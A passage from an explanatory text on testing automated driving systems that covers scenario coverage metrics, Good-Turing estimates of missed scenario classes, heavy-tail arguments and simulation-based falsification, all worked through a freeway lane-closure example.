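| Spacing of the cones | 5–25 metres | 12 |
| Gap between vehicles in the next lane | 1–6 seconds | 2.5 |
| Light on the road | 0.1–30 lux | 2 |

A logical scenario can also include probabilities and links between parameters. For instance, road crews set out longer rows on faster roads, and a description without that link would generate closures that rarely occur. Six parameters are still very few. Menzel and colleagues give the example of a car following a truck round a bend, where the truck's dimensions, weight and engine power could all be parameters too.

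*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a test case as a concrete scenario with criteria for passing. Here the car might pass if it either completes the merge or stops short of the cones, without hitting anything or forcing the vehicle behind to brake hard. ISO (2025) standardised this step in ISO 34505, which gives each test case an identifier, an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and an expected result. According to the scope text from BSI, the British standards body, the standard also includes criteria for evaluating test cases, such as a scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity, as well as methods for judging how well the tests cover the requirements and the operating domain.

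### A million tests or a hundred

Ten values for each of the six parameters make 10^6, or one million, concrete scenarios. If each takes a minute to simulate, a thousand computers can finish them in 17 hours, so running the full grid is practical for this one logical scenario. With six more parameters, such as road curvature and surface wetness, the same computers would need 1,900 years.

Pairwise testing requires much less. For any two parameters, every combination of their values has to occur in at least one test. Two parameters with ten values each have 100 combinations, and a test can contain only one of them, so the minimum is 100 tests.

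A simple construction comes close to that minimum. Give each parameter 11 levels, numbered 0 to 10, and number the parameters themselves k = 0 to 5. For every choice of two numbers a and b between 0 and 10, run one test in which parameter k has the level

a + k·b (mod 11),

which means the remainder after dividing by 11. Because 11 is a prime number, each pair of levels of any two parameters occurs exactly once in the 121 tests. An evaluator who wants only ten levels can replace the eleventh with any of the others and still have every pair. The construction works for up to 11 parameters, at which point the full grid has 100 billion tests.

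However, most combinations of three conditions never occur in the tests. Six parameters form 20 sets of three, each with 1,000 combinations of levels, so there are 20,000 triples. Each test contains 20 of them, so 121 tests contain at most 2,420, or 12%.

How much this matters depends on how wide a range of conditions triggers the fault. Suppose the car merges badly when the light is low, the gap is short and the cones are far apart. If this happens only at the worst level of all three, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the 121 tests include that combination. If it happens throughout the worst three levels of each, two or three of the tests should trigger it. Pairwise testing is popular for ordinary software because many software faults depend on one or two settings. This is less clearly true of a merge at night, where several mildly unfavourable conditions can together cause a failure.

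The results also don't give a failure rate, because the tests include extreme values as often as common ones. Menzel and colleagues objected in 2018 that combinatorial methods generate tests systematically but provide no way to determine meaningful coverage. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same criticism in its review of existing approaches.

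### When a grid can settle a continuous range

Even the million-test grid leaves infinitely many concrete scenarios untested between its points. The evaluator can still judge all of them from the test results if they know how fast the outcome can change between points.

Rescale every parameter so that its range runs from 0 to 1. In each test, measure a safety margin, such as the car's smallest clearance from any cone or vehicle. Now suppose that the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two scenarios (L is called a Lipschitz constant). On a grid with spacing h in d dimensions, the point furthest from any test is the centre of a cell. By Pythagoras' theorem its distance from the nearest test is h√d/2, so its margin can be at most L·h·√d/2 smaller than the margin measured there. If every measured margin exceeds

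L·h·√d/2,

the margin is positive everywhere, and the car hits nothing in any closure within the ranges.

With ten levels placed at the midpoints of ten equal intervals, h is 0.1. If L is 5 metres, every measured clearance on the six-parameter grid must be more than 5 × 0.1 × √6/2 = 0.61 metres. A smallest clearance of 0.8 metres meets this requirement. If the smallest clearance is 0.3 metres, the evaluator would need at least 21 levels per parameter, which is 86 million tests.

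Nobody knows a usable L for a large learned policy. The network's weights limit how much each layer can enlarge a difference in its input, and multiplying these limits gives an L for the whole network. But if 50 layers could each double a difference, that L is about 10^15, and no grid is fine enough for that. The real network is almost certainly far less sensitive, because the layers don't all enlarge the same differences, but this calculation can't establish by how much. In a closed loop, small deviations can also grow with every step, as they did for the car drifting towards the cones.

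Measuring L doesn't work either, because the steepest change between neighbouring tests is only a lower limit on L, and the output could change much more steeply between them. The steering network that steered into a guard rail when the image was slightly darker had this kind of steep change between similar inputs.

Sometimes no finite L exists. With a gap of 2.50 seconds the car may merge ahead of a truck, and with 2.49 seconds it may wait for the truck to pass. The two paths are so different that the margin can jump. This isn't necessarily a defect, because careful human drivers also have to choose one or the other.

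The six parameters also don't determine the camera image, so two closures with identical values can look different. *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (Weissensteiner and Stettinger, 2024) cites work by Mori and colleagues in which certain ways of choosing discrete scenarios could not support a safety argument for neural networks. Those experiments dealt only with perception.

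### Counting situations

Without L, the evaluator has to assume that the car behaves similarly in similar scenarios. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis and propose a measure for robots that makes it explicit. They count situations in the outside world because a robot's software and requirements may omit some of them. If the software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather, a tester might try all three and never discover that the software makes no provision for snow.

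In their view, a usable measure must be a percentage, and 100% must be achievable in practice. Miles driven can't be expressed as a percentage because they have no upper limit, and neither can faults found, because nobody knows the total. A requirement to test every possible road map is ruled out because nobody could reach 100%.

The paper's example is a simulated car that meets other road users at junctions. Roads can leave a junction in any combination of four directions, which gives 15 junction shapes, and the other road user can be a car, a bicycle, a heavy goods vehicle or a pedestrian. One criterion requires the car to meet every shape and every kind of road user at least once, which makes 15 + 4 = 19 items to cover. A stricter criterion requires it to meet every kind of road user at every shape, which makes 15 × 4 = 60. If a tester does 15 runs, one at each shape, and rotates through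 the four kinds of road user, the runs score 100% on the first criterion and 25% on the second.

The stricter criterion is more likely to expose a fault such as the car starting its turn before a long truck has cleared the junction. But the truck might come from a harmless direction, and Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that a tester could tick all 60 boxes without triggering the fault. They suggest doing several varied runs for each box, perhaps ten. If the car fails in 10% of the runs that belong in a box, ten random runs will include at least one failure 65% of the time.

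Measured coverage also depends on whether testers count scenarios before or after a run. Before a run, a tester knows only that the map contains a certain junction and a truck, but afterwards they can check whether the car met the truck there. When testers count afterwards, a simulated lane closure counts only if the car was still in the closing lane when it reached the closure.

The evidence that situation coverage finds more faults than random testing is weak. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) compared the two methods on a simple simulated car with planted faults and found a very slight advantage for situation coverage. *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing* (Proma and Alexander, 2023) made a similar comparison at an intersection under varied environmental conditions and found no advantage.

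A likely reason is that random tests fill boxes too. If 60 boxes are equally likely, filling them all takes about 280 random runs on average, which a fast simulator can do easily. Guided testing should help more when each run takes a lot of time or money, or when some boxes are rare. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) has since applied the idea to a drone in a mine. For quick simulated tests, the better reason to measure situation coverage is that it shows which boxes are still empty.

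### Checking the data behind the scenarios

Many developers extract their scenarios from recordings of real traffic, so their tests will lack anything that is missing from the recordings or that the extraction software overlooks. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, use separate measures for these two problems. Type I coverage measures whether the collected scenarios include all relevant aspects of the ODD, and Type II coverage measures whether they include everything relevant in the recordings.

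For Type I, they sort scenarios into categories, such as "another vehicle cuts in", and attach tags, such as "truck" or "vehicle on the left". Let N(g, k) be the number of scenarios in category k with tag g. If there are G tags and K categories, and the evaluator wants n examples of every combination, then

tag coverage = Σ min(n, N(g, k)) / (n·G·K),

where the sum runs over all the combinations. The minimum prevents a thousand examples of one combination from making up for the absence of another.

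They tried this on HighD, a set of drone recordings of over 100,000 vehicles on German motorways, using 10 categories and 18 tags. With n = 10, tag coverage was 100%. With n = 100, coverage calculated from their published counts is 96.6%, because 9 of the 180 combinations have fewer than 100 examples. Eight of these nine involve the recorded car changing lanes close to other vehicles, as a car has to do at a lane closure. None of the 18 tags concerns weather, light or roadworks, so a dataset can reach 100% coverage without including any variation in them.

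For Type II, the simplest measure is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. For HighD it was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle did anything that fitted a category. Adding a "no leading vehicle" category raised the share to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two very generic categories, driving on a motorway and driving on any other road, would also give 100%.

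Another of their measures, the share of nearby vehicles that have a main part in some scenario, is harder to satisfy. On HighD it reached 100% only for vehicles in the same lane and within 10 metres ahead, and it dropped substantially when they included neighbouring lanes. A stricter version also checks that the scenario includes the vehicle during the time it is nearby. But all the Type II scores rise if the software detects scenarios that didn't happen. Adding rare categories improves Type II coverage but reduces the other type, because it leaves more combinations of category and tag with too few examples.

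### Weighting tests by probability

All these counts treat a common situation and a rare one alike. Weissensteiner and Stettinger instead give each test the probability of the values it represents. If a parameter has probability density f, a test that represents all values from a to b contributes

∫ f(x) dx, taken from a to b.

Suppose 60% of real closures have cones 10 to 15 metres apart. One test at 12 metres represents that range, so it contributes 60% for cone spacing. If the parameters are independent, the probability for a concrete scenario is the product of the probabilities for its parameters. The coverage of the logical scenario is the sum of these products over all tests.

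One suggested threshold is 99.73%, the share of a normal distribution that lies within three standard deviations of the mean. If tests cover 99.73% of the distribution of each of six independent parameters, their joint coverage is 0.9973^6, or 98.4%. A fleet that encounters 10,000 closures would still encounter about 160 of the most unusual ones, with at least one value outside the tested ranges.

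A loophole in this method lets a provider claim that a single test represents an entire range. Weissensteiner and Stettinger describe two providers who both report complete or nearly complete coverage, although one has tested far more finely. They propose also reporting the variance of the values that each test represents. If a parameter is spread evenly between 0 and 1, one test and ten evenly spaced tests both give 100% coverage, but the variance is 1/12 for the single test and 1/1,200 for each of the ten.

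Test values can also be chosen by clustering, which places more tests at values that are common in real traffic. In two example scenarios at a real intersection, this needed 83% and 76% fewer tests than treating all values as equally likely. But the reduction comes from testing rare values less, and a learned policy has usually had the least training on those. The probabilities are also specific to one operational profile, so the same tests would have a different score in a city where road crews space their cones differently.

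### Other properties of a set of scenarios

*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a review led by the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes six families of metric, only one of which is coverage.

| Family | What it measures | Example at the closed lane |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether a description contains all the necessary information | Whether the file specifies the light as well as the cones |
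| Coverage | How much of the ODD the set addresses | Share of closure types with at least one test |
| Criticality | How close the scenario comes to harm | Time to collision with the vehicle behind |
| Diversity | How much the scenarios differ | Whether 1,000 merges follow nearly the same path |
| Exposure | How often the scenario occurs | Closures per 1,000 hours of driving |
| Complexity | How demanding the scenario is | Number of vehicles to track during the merge |

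Three of these families correspond to frequency, criticality and complexity in ISO 34505. A scenario set can score well on one family and badly on another. A set of a thousand difficult but nearly identical merges has high criticality and low diversity. A random sample of ordinary driving may represent exposure well but contain almost nothing critical.

The review also sorts existing coverage measures by the two conditions that Alexander and colleagues set. Some measures give no percentage. For example, a count of distinct sequences of manoeuvres can't be converted to a percentage because nobody knows how many sequences are possible. Another measure draws an ellipsoid around each recorded scenario in the parameter space and estimates how much of the space the ellipsoids could eventually fill. This gives a percentage, but it can reach 100% only with infinite data. Even when a measure can reach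 100%, a lower score may be harmless, because some of the empty boxes describe combinations that don't occur, such as rain inside a tunnel.

### How the classes change the score

Suppose a developer simulates 500 lane closures at night, some on lit roads and some on unlit ones. All are on the right-hand side and marked with upright cones. One evaluator puts all lane closures in a single class, so coverage is 100%. Another divides them by light (day, lit night or unlit night), side (left or right) and marker (cones, barrels or barriers). That makes 18 classes, of which the tests cover two, or 11%. A third evaluator also distinguishes markers that are upright, out of place or knocked flat, which makes 54 classes and reduces coverage to below 4%.

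The car has done the same thing in all three cases. Splitting closures by the day of the week would lower the score again and probably add nothing, so a finer division isn't always better. A class should group situations in which the car behaves alike. An evaluator can partly check this by running varied tests within the class and splitting it if some pass and others fail. But if every test has upright cones, running more of them won't show whether the car behaves differently when cones have fallen over.

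Developers also have an incentive to draw broad classes, because these are easier to fill. Fixing the classes before testing begins and publishing them with the score would help. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) proposes a standard map of ODD coverage and a scheme for rating scenarios by complexity and risk, so that results from different groups are comparable. A shared map would stop developers from choosing classes that inflate their scores, but everyone using it would miss the scenarios it omits.

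### Features that no list contains

Some features that affect a network may not appear in any ODD description. The TNO-led review gives the example of the colour of the vehicle in front. A scenario that omits this colour is incomplete if the car's response depends on it, but the colour is irrelevant if the car doesn't use cameras. The colours of nearby buildings can also change the background of a camera image, and few scenario descriptions would include them. At a lane closure, the same could be true of worn reflective bands on the cones, dirt on the lens or the flashing light on a maintenance truck.

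This makes it hard to meet Weissensteiner and Stettinger's requirement that a coverage method not depend on the particular driving system, because the relevant features differ between systems. Even the developers of an end-to-end policy may not know which features are relevant to it.

Learned representations may offer a way around the problem. *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (2024) uses an encoder, a pretrained network, to turn each recorded scenario into a list of numbers called an embedding. A second component predicts how difficult the scenario is. The method then clusters scenarios by embedding and difficulty and samples validation tests from the clusters, so nobody has to name the features that distinguish one cluster from another. Because the scenarios come from real driving logs, the results can also be used to estimate performance in situations the car is likely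 to encounter.

Coverage still depends on the choice of classes, because someone has to choose the encoder and the clustering method. An encoder that mainly represents how vehicles move might give flat and upright cones almost the same embedding. The driving policy's own internal representation has the advantage of reflecting what the policy responds to, but it may also reflect the policy's errors. If the policy wrongly treats flat cones as litter, its representation may well put them in the same cluster as litter, and one passed test with a plastic bag would then count as coverage of flat cones.

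Generated scenes can help fill a gap in coverage once someone has noticed it. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026), from the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, shows a synthetic scene made from a written description for this purpose. An engineer who notices that no test includes knocked-over cones could request hundreds of versions without waiting to encounter them on the road, though the images would still have to affect the policy as real ones would. A language model could write thousands of scene descriptions, and some would probably mention knocked-over cones, but even with a very long list, engineers couldn't tell how much of what happens on real freeways was still missing.

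## Estimating how much the scenario catalogue has missed

The driving log behind a catalogue is a better guide to what the catalogue lacks than its length is. If many kinds of encounter appear in the log only once, the fleet has probably missed others by chance, whereas few kinds are probably missing if nearly all of them appear many times.

Coverage, in the statistical sense, is the probability that the next encounter belongs to a class already in the log, which equals one minus the missing mass. At 99% coverage, the next encounter has a one in a hundred chance of belonging to a new class, however many classes the catalogue contains.

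### Counting the classes that turned up once

The standard estimate comes from Alan Turing's wartime work on the German navy's Enigma codes. According to McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*, the Germans chose three-letter sequences from a book and tended to reuse some of them, such as those at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current sequence had come up before. His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

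Take a log of m encounters, remove one, and check whether its class appears among the rest. If it doesn't, the remaining log would have given no warning of that encounter. This happens only when the class occurs exactly once in the full log. If n₁ classes occur once, then n₁ of the m possible removals have this result, which suggests the estimate

missing mass ≈ n₁/m.

Algebraically, n₁/m and the missing mass have nearly the same expected value. A class with probability p is absent from all m encounters with probability (1 − p)^m, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)^m over all classes. The class occurs exactly once with probability m·p·(1 − p)^(m−1). Adding these probabilities over all classes and dividing by m gives the expected value of n₁/m, which is the sum of p(1 − p)^(m−1). The two sums differ only by a factor of (1 − p) in each term, and McAllester and Schapire show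 that the estimate is too high by at most 1/m on average.

Suppose a fleet has logged 50,000 encounters and 60 classes occur only once. The estimated missing mass is 60/50,000, or 0.12%, so estimated coverage is 99.88%. The average bias of the estimate is at most 0.002 percentage points. About 1,200 of the next million encounters should belong to classes that are not in the log.

### How far off the estimate can be

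An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular log. McAllester and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ n₁/m + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/m).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. Multiplying the constant, 4.56, by the square root, 0.00905, gives a margin of 4.1 percentage points, so the upper limit is about 4.2%. At that limit, about 42,000 of every million encounters would belong to unseen classes, 35 times the point estimate. Shrinking the margin to 0.12 points would take 59 million encounters.

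The bound is this wide because it has to hold for every possible distribution of classes. Acharya, Bao and colleagues calculated that the estimate's mean squared error is about 0.608/m for the least favourable distribution. At 50,000 encounters, that is a typical error of 0.35 percentage points, still three times the estimate.

The log in the example is very different from those worst cases. If classes making up 4% of all encounters were missing, about 2,000 classes would typically occur once, rather than 60. A common approximation for the standard error, based on the log's own counts, is √(n₁ + 2n₂)/m, where n₂ is the number of classes that occur twice. If n₂ is 30, the standard error is 0.022 points and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.08% to 0.16%. This range is more realistic than the 4.2% limit, but it is not guaranteed. An evaluator who needs a guarantee has to accept the 4.2% limit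 or collect far more data.

Both calculations assume that encounters are independent draws, which is a bigger problem. If forty cars pass the same knocked-over cones in one night, the log contains forty encounters with flat cones, and the class no longer counts as a singleton even though the fleet has come across flat cones only once. Counting each road closure once, however many cars pass it, would remove this error.

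The opposite problem arises when one drive contains several new classes, as a drive through a flooded town might. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary program. After 99 test runs, four parts of the program have run exactly once, so the estimate is 4/99, or 0.04. The hundredth run enters a long branch and raises the number of such parts to 1,021, so the estimate becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one part that has run only once. Three of the 100 runs do, which gives an estimate of 3%. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the usual estimate's.

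The same correction works for driving. Suppose the 50,000 encounters come from 2,000 drives and the 60 singletons all fall within 25 of those drives. The chance that the next drive includes something new is then about 25/2,000, or 1.25%.

### Software testing as species discovery

Lee and Böhme's work builds on an analogy between testing software and surveying wildlife. An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest finds the common species quickly and misses many rare ones. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each test input as an insect and the program behaviour it triggers as its species. The inputs come from a fuzzer, a program that automatically generates them in large numbers. If the fuzzer has run for a week without finding a bug, testers can use ecologists' formulas to estimate how likely the next input is to trigger a new behaviour.

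The probability that the next input reveals a new species is an upper bound on the residual risk, the chance that this input triggers an undiscovered bug, because each bug counts as its own species. For a car, the same argument works only if the classes distinguish outcomes, such as "merged in time" and "hit a cone". Otherwise, a new failure could fall into a broad class that has already been seen, such as "lane closure".

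Even with such classes, the species estimate gives a weak upper limit on the failure rate. If the car itself drove all 50,000 encounters without failing, the 3/n rule gives a limit of 0.006% per encounter, a twentieth of the estimated missing mass. The species estimate is more useful when the log comes from human driving and the developer has built tests from it, because it then estimates how often the car will meet something the developer has no test for.

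Ecologists also estimate the number of missing species, not just their share of the population. According to a study that Böhme cites, Earth has about 8.7 million species and biologists have found only 14% of them. By a formula from the statistician Anne Chao, the number of unseen classes is at least n₁²/(2n₂), which is 60 in the example. If the log contains 300 classes, the fleet has found at most about 83% of all classes, although the classes it has found account for 99.88% of encounters. There could be thousands more that are too rare to have affected the counts.

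Böhme tested the estimates on six security-critical programs with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as testing went on, even though the fuzzer favoured inputs similar to those that had already produced new behaviour. Developers also influence what their fleets encounter, for example by sending cars to look for roadworks. The estimate then applies to that driving, and could be too high or too low for customers' trips.

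### When to stop collecting data

A saturation curve plots the number of distinct classes against the number of encounters. It rises steeply at first and then flattens, and developers may take the flat part to mean they have enough data. The slope at any point is the missing mass, or the expected number of new classes per encounter. In the example, the last 5,000 encounters added about six classes to a total of 300. The curve would look flat, but a large fleet would still meet something new every day.

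*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) builds classes from a tree of features, so the total number of possible classes is known and software can list the missing ones. The paper predicts that classes combining several rare events will require more and more data.

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) base a stopping rule on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many football stickers a collector must buy to complete the album. They take the scenario types in a log with their frequencies and add one hypothetical type with a chosen probability p. They then simulate drawing types at random until every type has come up, repeating this many times to find how many draws are enough in, say, 99% of the simulations. If the real log is longer than that and contains no such new type, they call the catalogue complete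 for types with a probability of at least p.

For an invented highway distribution with 45 types, they calculated that a p of 1 in 10,000 requires 46,561 samples, so a log of 50,000 samples is large enough. If p is 1 in 100,000, the requirement rises to 512,982 samples and the same log is too small.

When the hypothetical type is much rarer than the known ones, the evaluator hardly needs a simulation. The formula for failure-free miles can be used instead, with a new type in place of a crash. It gives about 4.6/p draws for 99% confidence, where p is the chance that a draw is of the hypothetical type. If p is 1 in 10,000, that is about 46,000 draws.

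Hauer and colleagues conclude that there is a 99% probability that no such type exists, but the calculation shows only that a log of this length would include any one type of that frequency 99% of the time. If there were a hundred such types, 50,000 samples would have about a 49% chance of missing at least one. The rule also leaves out the combined probability of rarer types. The log with 60 singletons is long enough to rule out any one missing class as common as 1 in 10,000, yet about one encounter in 833 still comes from a missing class.

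The choice of classes can change the answer roughly tenfold. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the same rule to the HighD motorway recordings, using a neural network to sort the scenarios. With p at 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, the number of samples required was:

| Number of classes | Samples required |
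|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

Their training set had 9,841 samples, which was more than enough for 64 classes but only a third of the number needed for 128. The jump in required size probably comes from a single class with one sample. At a frequency of 1 in 9,841, that class alone would require about 29,500 draws to reappear with 95% confidence. The researchers had also selected the samples so that lane keeping and lane changes in each direction were about equally common, so the class frequencies differ from those of real motorway traffic. The sample sizes therefore illustrate the method but are of little use for deciding how much driving a developer should record.

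*Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues, 2019) gives a test for whether enough data have been collected on the variation within a known type of scenario. For lane closures, the test would show whether the data are good enough to estimate how often each combination of speed, gap and cone spacing occurs. The error is the expected squared difference between the estimated probability density and the true one, added up over all values. Collection can stop when this error is small enough.

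With the usual smoothing methods and d parameters, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(d+4)). Halving the error takes 2.4 times as much data for one parameter and 5.7 times as much for six. In their later work on coverage metrics, de Gelder and colleagues point out that this measure can never reach 100%. It also depends mostly on common values, where the density is high, so a dataset can score well while containing almost no closures with very short gaps.

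### Light and heavy tails

Developers usually collect data to fix what goes wrong. How much the fixes help depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the rare classes. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first world has 100 types of surprise, and the second has 100,000, each a thousand times rarer.

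Suppose the developer drives a billion test miles in each world and then fixes every type of surprise that came up. If there are N types and each occurs at rate r per mile, the chance that a given type never comes up in T miles is e^(−rT). The rate of surprises after the fixes is therefore N·r·e^(−rT).

| | Light tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between occurrences of each type | 100 million | 100 billion |
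| Surprises in a billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Types that came up | 100 | about 1,000 |
| Types that came up exactly once | 0 | about 990 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | 22 billion | 1.01 million |

Fixes remove almost all of the danger if the tail is light, but with a heavy tail the developer makes ten times as many fixes and the car is 1% better. Halving the rate of surprises would take 69 billion miles, about 250 times as far as Waymo's driverless cars have driven. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe, and that cars also need to detect unfamiliar situations.

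This assumes that each fix works and eliminates exactly one type. A learned policy might generalise, so that training on flat cones also helps with fallen barriers. But in the heavy-tailed world, each fix would have to eliminate about 70 types to halve the rate of surprises. Fixes can also fail. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

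Little field evidence shows which world is closer to real driving. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) found that researchers often discussed the long tail but had neither defined it nor analysed its properties. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes the distribution as long-tailed and only "potentially" heavy-tailed. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail" in his 2018 slides, though he is more confident in his recent article. He argues that companies, by relying on remote assistants, are in effect admitting that they cannot catch all the edge cases. That is suggestive, but remote assistants would also be useful in a light-tailed world until engineers had finished the fixes.

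A company with a large fleet could get much better evidence by counting how often surprises repeat in its own records. Both worlds produce 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, but nearly all are repeats in the light-tailed world, while 99% are of types seen only once in the heavy-tailed world. Publishing these counts would therefore be more informative than publishing the total number of surprises. The counts would have to include repeats of problems that engineers have already fixed, because otherwise every type would appear to occur once.

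### What a small missing mass leaves open

Like the other coverage scores, the missing mass depends on the choice of classes. The estimate is zero if all driving is one class and 100% if every camera frame is its own class.

The estimate also assumes that the operational profile stays the same. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal mountain scenarios. Suppose a tenth of the fleet moves to a snowy city where 2% of encounters are of kinds missing from the log. The missing mass for the whole fleet rises from 0.12% to about 0.31%, but no one could have predicted the increase from the old log. The high-probability bound also fails, because it assumes that future encounters come from the same distribution as past ones.

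Finally, the missing mass is a probability and doesn't measure harm. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. The odds of winning the Powerball jackpot are about 1 in 292 million, so a sample of a million tickets will almost certainly contain no winner. That unseen outcome adds very little to the missing mass, but a jackpot of $292 million adds about a dollar to the expected value of each ticket.

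Unseen classes may also be harmless. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* notes that not every rare case is difficult, even if the developers never saw it. Suppose a car has one encounter per mile, and 1,200 encounters per million miles belong to unseen classes. Average human drivers have about 0.22 serious-injury crashes over that distance. The unseen classes alone would match that rate if one in 5,500 of those encounters ended in a serious injury. The car's actual rate could be much lower if it slows down and stops when it is unsure, or much higher if it confidently drives on. The evaluator has to test the car in situations that the log does not contain to find out.

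## Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can place a car in situations that no driving log contains, and a crash there hurts nobody. But most simulated driving is as uneventful as real driving, so running random simulations finds failures slowly. Evaluators instead use search algorithms, which choose each new test based on how close the car came to harm in earlier ones.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any course of events in which the system breaks a stated safety requirement. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability. Failure probability estimation estimates how often the system fails. Falsification succeeds even if it finds only a crash that would happen once in a million years, which barely affects the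 failure rate. The methods in the survey treat the system as a black box, running it and observing the result without analysing its internals.

### From a requirement to a number

Suppose people are working behind the cones at the closed freeway lane, and the car must never come within 2 metres of a worker. Engineers can write this in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. If d is the distance to the nearest worker in metres, the requirement is

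□(d ≥ 2),

where the box means "at every moment".

Checking this gives only a yes or no, and almost every run gives a yes, so a search would have nothing to guide it. Robustness replaces the answer with a number that is positive when the run meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't. Here it is

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 2).

If the car's closest approach is 3.1 metres, ρ is 1.1. If it is 1.4 metres, ρ is −0.6.

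As written, the requirement also forbids a car from stopping beside a worker. The evaluator could allow short distances when the speed v is at most 1 metre per second, so that the requirement becomes □(d ≥ 2 or v ≤ 1). "At every moment" takes the minimum over time and "or" takes the larger of two numbers, which gives

ρ = min over t of max(d(t) − 2, 1 − v(t)).

A car that passes at a distance of 1.4 metres and a speed of 0.5 metres per second scores max(−0.6, 0.5) = 0.5 at that moment, which is acceptable. At the same distance and 8 metres per second, it scores max(−0.6, −7) = −0.6. An "and" takes the smaller number and a "not" reverses the sign, so the same rules can score much longer requirements.

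The formula now compares metres with metres per second, which is arbitrary. Corso and colleagues warn that the quantity with the larger numbers can dominate the score. Dividing each quantity by its typical range helps if the evaluator knows that range.

The search then minimises ρ over the scenario's parameters. These could be the six from the earlier closed-lane example, such as the light and the gap in the next lane, plus the moment when a worker steps towards the traffic. Simulated annealing, one of the simplest methods, changes the parameters slightly at random and runs the simulation again. If ρ falls, it continues from the new values. If ρ rises by Δ, it continues from them with probability e^(−βΔ). With β = 2, it accepts a rise of 0.3 metres 55% of the time and a rise of 2 metres 2% of the time. Accepting some rises allows it to leave a region where every small change makes the car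 safer but a large change would cause a crash. The search ends when ρ drops below zero or the budget runs out.

This works best if the score worsens gradually on the way to a failure. As cones tilt towards lying flat, however, the car might keep the same distance from the workers until its network stops recognising the cones, and then drive straight into the closed lane. Robustness would not fall beforehand, so the search would do little better than random testing. Adding the perception module's confidence in the cones to the score might help, because that confidence could fall steadily with the angle. A pure end-to-end policy has no such output to measure.

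Two open-source tools, both published in 2019, do much of this work. Scenic is a programming language for describing random scenes. A few lines can specify a car, a row of cones ahead of it and a worker somewhere behind the cones, and the program generates as many examples as the tester wants. Its developers generated images in which one car partly hides another, and a car detector did better on such images after training on some of them. VerifAI, from an overlapping group of researchers, runs the falsification loop. In one demonstration, a simulated car had to change lanes to avoid a broken-down vehicle marked with cones. The search found a crash in which the broken-down vehicle was orange and the network failed to recognise the orange cones in front of it. The search could find this crash only because the vehicle's colour was a parameter.

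The main uncertainty for a factory robot may be what people do. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) searches for dangerous behaviour by a worker who brings parts to a robot arm. Four possible actions at each of six steps give 4^6 = 4,096 sequences, and five values for each of three motion parameters, such as walking speed, raise the total to 512,000 behaviours. The method first removes impossible sequences, such as putting down a part before picking one up. It then favours sequences that differ from the normal routine by only a few basic errors, such as skipping a step or swapping two.

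The danger score is zero when the robot is slow. When the robot moves fast, the score is e^(−distance) if it doesn't touch the worker, and 1 plus the ratio of the collision force to its permitted limit if it does. Any contact at speed therefore scores higher than any near miss.

### Looking for likely failures

A falsifier that controls the worker at the lane closure may make the worker jump in front of the car, which violates the requirement but reveals little about the car. Adaptive stress testing (AST) tries to avoid such results by rewarding the search when it finds likely failures.

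Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that controls disturbances, such as braking by another driver or errors in the car's sensors. At each step, the adversary observes the state s of the simulation, chooses a disturbance x and receives a reward of log p(x | s), the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. If the run ends without a failure, the adversary also receives a large penalty. The log probabilities add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so if the penalty is large enough, the adversary gets the highest total reward by finding the most likely sequence that leads to a failure.

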